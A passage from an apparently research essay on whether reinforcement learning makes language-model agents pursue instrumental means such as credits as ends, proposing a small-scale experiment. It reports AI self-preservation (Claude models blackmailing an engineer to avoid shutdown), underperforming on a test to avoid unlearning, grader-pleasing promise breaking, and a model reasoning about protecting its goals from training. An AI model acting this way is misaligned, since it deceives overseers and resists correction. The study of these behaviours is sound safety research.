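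Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase tool use. *WebSeer* (2025) describes a search agent that at first used its tools too little. After supervised training to imitate examples, it typically made about 10 calls per question and sometimes as many as 50. Reinforcement learning then made it search more sparingly, but it still rarely made fewer than five calls, although the reward didn't penalise it for making fewer. Those remaining calls might be a leftover habit or sensible checking. Testing the agent on easy questions with the answer already in the prompt would help to distinguish the two.

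### What happens to a model during reinforcement learning

Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model. Its training began with supervised examples, continued with pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

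They used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its 76 tasks describe situations in which an AI system might evade shutdown, hack computers, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to be aligned or deceive people. The model writes how it would respond, and another language model scores the answer from 0 to 1. An answer that scores at least 0.5 counts as instrumental.

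| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for the fall from 25.0% to 11.8%, while the main text gives 0.009 and 0.02. The discrepancy matters little. Between the two checkpoints, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 changed the other way, and a two-sided sign test on those changes gives a p-value of about 0.02. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

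The scoring is a more serious problem. GPT-4o scored the answers, and Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score them again. The two agreed on 68.75% of answers on average, but on only 55.3% at the peak. After supervised training, they agreed on 75.0% of answers, exactly the share GPT-4o had counted as not instrumental. For the final model, both figures were 88.2%. At both checkpoints, the average gap between the judges' scores also equalled GPT-4o's average score. We would expect this pattern if Gemini had scored almost every answer near zero. The rise and fall may therefore appear mainly in GPT-4o's scores.

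The limit on answer length could also have contributed to the fall. Alparslan and colleagues cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If the model began reasoning at greater length during training, the limit would have cut off more of its answers before it reached a plan.

Even with perfect scoring, the benchmark would measure what the model writes about a situation, not a drive. The model has no tools and loses nothing by describing a power grab. Some prompts also invite one. In one example, the model has to organise a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt includes a question about steps that people might not notice. There is no matched version in which the extra influence would be useless, so the score can't distinguish a residual drive from a competent understanding of what would help.

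The training tasks are also a poor test of Ngo's prediction. Solving a maths or coding problem rarely requires money, influence or protection from shutdown, so these means were probably useful in almost none of the tasks. We would then expect no new drive under either Ngo's prediction or shared competence.

Giving the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, what it rewards is useful in nearly every training task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this behavior in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took early and late checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.

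Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise. At the early checkpoint, 40% of runs broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion, compared with 24% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. Sensitivity to the grader's preferences also rose on average across 14 coding tests. Sensitivity to differences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the late model wasn't simply better at acting on whatever it had read.

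This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency that is rewarded across many environments. It is only indirect evidence about means becoming ends, because the grader's approval is the source of the reward, whereas a key is only a step towards it. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that seeks it for another purpose. A more direct test would make approval useless, for example by convincing the model that no grader will see its work.

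In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found stronger misaligned motives in Qwen models when step-by-step thinking was on than when it was off. Their measure includes power-seeking, which they define as a sub-goal that helps with the assigned task, so a higher score could reflect better planning. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

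No published study seems to have offered an agent a useless resource both before and after reinforcement learning on many realistic computer tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) comes closer to this kind of training. It attributes the result of one reinforcement learning run to legitimate exploration, but in another run, where a language model provided the reward, the agent learned to compact instead of explore. The reward can so affect whether exploration grows at all, but exploration could count as a drive only if the agent kept exploring in tasks with nothing left to find.

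*Reach or Solve?* (2026) describes a problem with such a comparison. Two checkpoints given the same task can act differently from the start and soon be in different situations. If the later checkpoint claims useless credits more often, this may only be because it more often reached the page that offers them. The experimenter can avoid this problem by starting both checkpoints from the same point in a recorded session, when the date still needs correcting and the offer of credits is already on the screen.

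## What small-environment results can say about frontier language-model agents

Suppose an experimenter runs the crossed design in mazes and finds that agents keep fetching useless keys only if the key was nearly always useful in training. A frontier model trained on thousands of computer tasks in which extra computing credits nearly always help might also claim credits it doesn't need. Whether the maze result carries over depends on what the two systems have in common. They might share the pressure that training puts on them, the training algorithm, the way they represent goals, or only a pattern in the results.

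### Selection pressure

Selection pressure is the best candidate for a finding that carries over to frontier language-model agents. An agent gains c(1 − p) by telling useful keys from useless ones, where c is the reward lost on a wasted detour and p is the share of keys that are useful. Neither c nor p depends on the size of the network or on what it learned beforehand.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a more general argument. They study how reinforcement learning changes traits that the reward doesn't target, and they arrive at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. Let s be 1 if an attempt at a task shows the trait, such as fetching the key, and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the attempt's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

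change in the share of attempts with the trait = Cov(ω, s)

If an agent fetches the key in half of its attempts, and an update makes those attempts 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the share of attempts in which it fetches the key rises from 50% to 55%.

The equation holds for both a maze network and a language model. Suppose a simple learner fetches the key equally often in every task, and its updates favour each attempt in proportion to how far the attempt's reward exceeds the average for that task. The covariance is then proportional to pb − c, where b is the number of steps a useful key saves. Fetching becomes more common whenever p is above c/b, which is also the threshold above which always fetching the key beats never fetching it.

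But the equation is only an accounting identity. Soubki and colleagues need the model from both before and after the update to calculate ω, so they can't use the equation to forecast what training will do to a larger model. It is more useful for measurement. They measure traits on tasks separate from the training tasks, and an experimenter could similarly measure key gathering under held-out goals that make the key useless. A positive covariance would mean that training under other goals was strengthening this useless gathering.

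Their main experiment with a language model varies something close to the useful share. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open-weight model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, and only correct answers earned reward. Depending on the run, the suggestion was right in 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the training questions. When the suggestion was right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

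At 50%, following every suggestion loses the reward on half of the training questions, so the model had a strong incentive to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. It may have been too weak to learn to do so. If it couldn't reliably work out sums like (36 + 22) × 6, it couldn't recognise a wrong suggestion, and following one wouldn't count as a residual drive. A frontier model could easily do the arithmetic. The formula therefore still applies to frontier models, but the difficulty of telling tasks apart changes a great deal with scale.

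In frontier training, c may often be low. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training sandboxes in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, so wasted steps don't lower the reward.

### Algorithms, goals and patterns

Maze agents and language models often learn by related methods. PPO, used to train many of the maze agents, and GRPO, commonly used for language models, both make actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. GRPO estimates the expected result by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need a network to estimate values. An experimenter therefore couldn't look for a goal-independent part in the value estimates of a model trained this way, and would have to examine the policy's preferences instead.

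Maze agents and language models differ more in the amount of experience they get. In the crossed design, a maze agent with a useful share of 90% encounters 6.4 million useless keys. In a run by Soubki and colleagues with 90% accurate suggestions, the language model sees 1,600 questions, about 160 of them with a wrong suggestion. A language model can learn from so few exceptions only if it already has concepts that fit them.

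A language model can usually tell from a new goal's wording what the goal requires, and this is the main argument against applying small-environment results to it. A maze agent learns what its goal input means only from reward, so it can easily confuse an unfamiliar goal with those it has practised. A language model told to "correct the date in this report" can infer from its earlier training that the task takes very little computing. It can also work out for each task whether credits would help, so it has less need of a drive to gather them than the limited learners that Singh and colleagues studied. It may still gather a lot, but mostly when its goal gives it a reason to.

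Sometimes small and large systems share only a general pattern, such as training in stages. Brown and Young present their mazes as a controlled, toy version of the multi-stage training behind frontier models. In those mazes, reversing the order of two training goals with a shared feature could considerably change what an agent ended up preferring. Language-model developers also have to choose an order for their training stages. The maze result is a reason to test whether order matters there too, but it gives little indication of whether it does.

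The effects of training can differ even between two language models. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a version of o3 more sensitive to what its grader rewards. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) does report transfer between model sizes. AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the strongest methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though the jump from a maze network to a frontier model is far bigger.

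The best reason to use small agents anyway is that the experimenter controls their training. An experimenter can choose every training task, leave out certain goals and train 50 agents in each regime. Nobody outside an AI company can do this with a frontier model. Experiments in mazes can show that a mechanism exists and when it operates, which gives researchers something specific to look for in larger models.

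### The Persona Selection Model

Ngo predicts that reward turns a means into an end. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) instead traces a language model's motives mainly to the text it learned from. During pretraining, the model learns to predict writing by and about people, which requires it to simulate many different characters. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with.

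Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code for simple tasks have later expressed a desire to harm people. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, because writing it is then a sign of obedience rather than malice.

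A model that claims credits for large jobs behaves like a competent system administrator, who wouldn't claim them just to correct a date. The persona account therefore predicts little useless gathering, even if credits were useful in every training task. But if the model sometimes claimed credits needlessly in training and wasn't penalized, it was behaving like a careless or greedy administrator. The persona account then predicts that it will also show other traits of such a person, like booking meeting rooms that nobody needs. If reward produced a drive instead, the model should seek whatever was useful in training, whether or not the resulting behavior resembles any human type.

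The two accounts can be combined. In a forum post, *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) describes reinforcement as improving the skill behind a rewarded behaviour and strengthening the motive for it, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on. Pretraining would then supply the motives, and reinforcement would select among them. Similarly, in a toy model by Soubki and colleagues, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, a trait that correlated with reward became more common, but only if some of the available actions displayed it from the start.

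Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They point out that networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, such as those that mastered chess and Go, can't have got their goal-directedness from simulated people. The maze agents are networks of this kind. But a language model can already simulate agents with all sorts of goals, and it would be easier for training to adapt that ability than to build a new one.

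Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to search for whichever character a user finds most engaging. The system would then have a drive for engagement, even if none of its characters did. They expect such a mechanism to be crude, easy to predict from the training, and unreliable in situations very different from those in training. If language models have anything like a maze agent's residual drive, this seems a likely form for it.

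More reinforcement learning should leave more room for such mechanisms. The evidence on how much models learn at this stage is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues, who found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, and Donoway and colleagues, who found that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The impression of Marks and colleagues is that the persona account did not get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, although training after pretraining grew substantially that year.

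One of their experiments compares a model before and after this later training. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide whether the model would get a problem about dice (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the pretrained version typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Later training had evidently created a preference, which affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The experiment shows that trained preferences can appear well outside the setting that produced them, but it doesn't establish whether this preference belongs to a character.

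### How far trained dispositions spread

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated something close to a convergent means. In fictional scenarios, older Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Staying active served the goal in the prompt, so this isn't a residual drive, but how the behaviour arose is still relevant here. Training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training in other abilities, or safety training might have hardly covered agents with tools, so that the model fell back on what it had read about AI systems in fiction.

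They think the gap in safety training is largely responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems, none of them specifically about blackmail, reduced the misbehaviour. Both findings fit the persona account well.

Their evidence against reward as a cause is weaker. It is partly that alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model. But the runs they describe used environments chosen to teach harmlessness, so they can't show how reinforcement on coding or office work affects a model's attitude to resources or shutdown.

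Their results on remedies are more informative. They generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such examples. Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice lowered the rate as much. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

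An experimenter who wants to stop a language model from gathering useless credits should therefore be wary of training it on thousands of near-identical tasks, which might suppress the habit only in those tasks. Explaining to the model why the credits are pointless might work better. A maze agent can't understand an explanation, so maze results about how to remove a drive may carry over to language models less well than results about how one forms.

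Kutasov and colleagues also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to conversations in which no tool was ever useful, and behaviour in the tests improved faster. At least one company's training has therefore included tasks in which an available means is no help. A maze experimenter would add the same kind of task to prevent a drive towards the means.

In a smaller Claude model, the effects of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. This resembles the persistence that Brown and Young found in mazes. But both stages of training pushed in the same direction, so the result doesn't show whether a disposition would survive training against it.

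Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic, reporting that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Poor generalisation is probably more typical, since Kutasov and colleagues chose to highlight techniques that had generalised surprisingly well. A residual drive, such as a habit of gathering, may therefore stay confined to tasks like those that produced it, but the effects of any training meant to remove it may be narrow too.

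### When the agent suspects a test

Unlike a maze agent, a language model has a concept of a test, and this can distort the results in either direction. A model with a drive to claim credits might leave them alone because it predicts that the examiners would disapprove. A model without that drive might claim them because an offer of unneeded credits looks like part of a puzzle.

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Kroiz et al., 2026) describes a case of apparent self-preservation. While taking an arithmetic test, DeepSeek R1 read in a file that its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn its skills if it scored above 50%. R1 can score close to 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its written reasoning suggested a more innocent explanation. The prompt said the developers wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model, and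 R1's reasoning often concluded that they wanted a low score.

When Kroiz and colleagues removed that sentence and rewrote the file in two different ways, low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2% of runs. The same approach reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to 0%. They conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the behaviour. That may be slightly too strong, because both rewrites may also have made the threat less prominent. One labelled the warning as something models should ignore, and the other moved it to a list of past changes at the bottom of the file. A companion post, *Why did my model do that?*, raises the general problem that it is hard to know exactly what such an edit changes.

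Their advice comes from building more than 20 environments. Three of their principles apply directly to the credits test:

- The instructions should have only one reasonable interpretation. If clarifying them makes the gathering disappear, the cause was probably ambiguity.
- Nothing in the environment should suggest both the behaviour and a reason for it. A note recommending that agents stock up on credits would spoil the test, while a line in an ordinary list of tools would not.
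- The situation should be one that could really occur, such as a shared server where other jobs do need credits.

They also recommend studying behaviour that has several plausible causes and that well-known tendencies of models don't already predict. These two principles are mainly for choosing cases worth investigating, and a test for drives doesn't have to start from puzzling behaviour. Still, if models are known to be over-thorough, a few needless claims would be weak evidence of anything else.

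Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues followed all five principles in their office tasks. They put most of the temptation in logs, schedules and policy documents, not in the prompt. They also included a variant identical to the baseline except that someone is watching the agent. The credits test could use the same comparison. An agent that claims fewer useless credits when watched is adjusting to its audience, but an agent that suspects a test in both versions would show no difference.

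Reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion helps, but Lindsey warns that this may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working more on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

Training can raise a similar problem with language models, though not with maze agents. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, that an action it takes now could become more likely later through training. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. But a model that reasons this way could also avoid gathering useless credits during training to preserve its preference for them. If gathering declined from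 one checkpoint to the next, the experimenter couldn't be sure that the drive had faded.

### An experiment between the two

Researchers could narrow the gap by training an open-weight language model further on computer tasks while varying the share of tasks in which a resource is useful. They could start from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint from before its reinforcement learning. The tasks would run on a simulated office server where some jobs need extra credits. Credits would be useful in 100%, 90% or 50% of the tasks, with either 8 or 64 kinds of goal, and every command would slightly reduce the agent's reward. At several points during training, the researchers would repeat the useless-credits test under held-out goals.

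Two additions would help separate the effects of reward from those of character. The experimenter could vary the AI's name and description in the test prompts, since the name alone made a large difference in experiments by Kutasov and colleagues. The experimenter could also train another copy of the model, without reinforcement learning, on invented documents about AI systems that stockpile credits. This would show what a drive learned only from text looks like.

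| Measurement | Reward made credits an end | The motive belongs to a character | The model works out when credits help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless claims before reinforcement learning | Few | Depends on the character | Few |
| Useful share of 50% in place of 100% | Fewer useless claims | Little change | Few claims either way |
| New name and description for the AI | Little change | Large change | Little change |
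| Related habits, such as booking unneeded rooms | No change | They increase too | No change |

The experimenter could also calculate the covariance from the Price equation after each update, using only the useless offers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework could help show whether useless claims spread because they accompanied success or for some other reason.

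The experiment seems affordable. Chen and colleagues trained their target model for about 30 minutes per attempt on a single H200 graphics processor, though agents that issue many commands would take longer. If each run matches the size used by Soubki and colleagues, with 100 updates, 16 tasks per update and eight attempts per task, it needs 12,800 attempts. At 2,000 tokens per attempt, and with one processor generating 2,000 tokens per second across parallel attempts, generation would take about 3.6 hours per run. Weight updates and testing might bring that to 7 hours. Six regimes with five runs each would then take roughly 210 processor-hours, which would cost less than $1,000 at an assumed $4 per hour.

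These figures are rough, and 100 updates may not be enough. If the credits are useful in 90% of tasks, each run would include only about 160 tasks in which they are useless. Training for ten times as long would probably still cost less than $10,000, which a university group could afford.

If the pattern from the mazes reappeared, it would hold for pretrained models given goals in language, and the main remaining difference from frontier agents would be scale. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a frontier model can acquire a tendency that an open model lacks, as the contrast between Olmo 3 and o3 suggests. Repeating the experiment at three or four sizes would show whether useless gathering grows or shrinks as models become more capable. If the effect transferred between sizes as far as the training methods of Chen and colleagues did, a result at 7 billion parameters would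 extend to about 33 billion.
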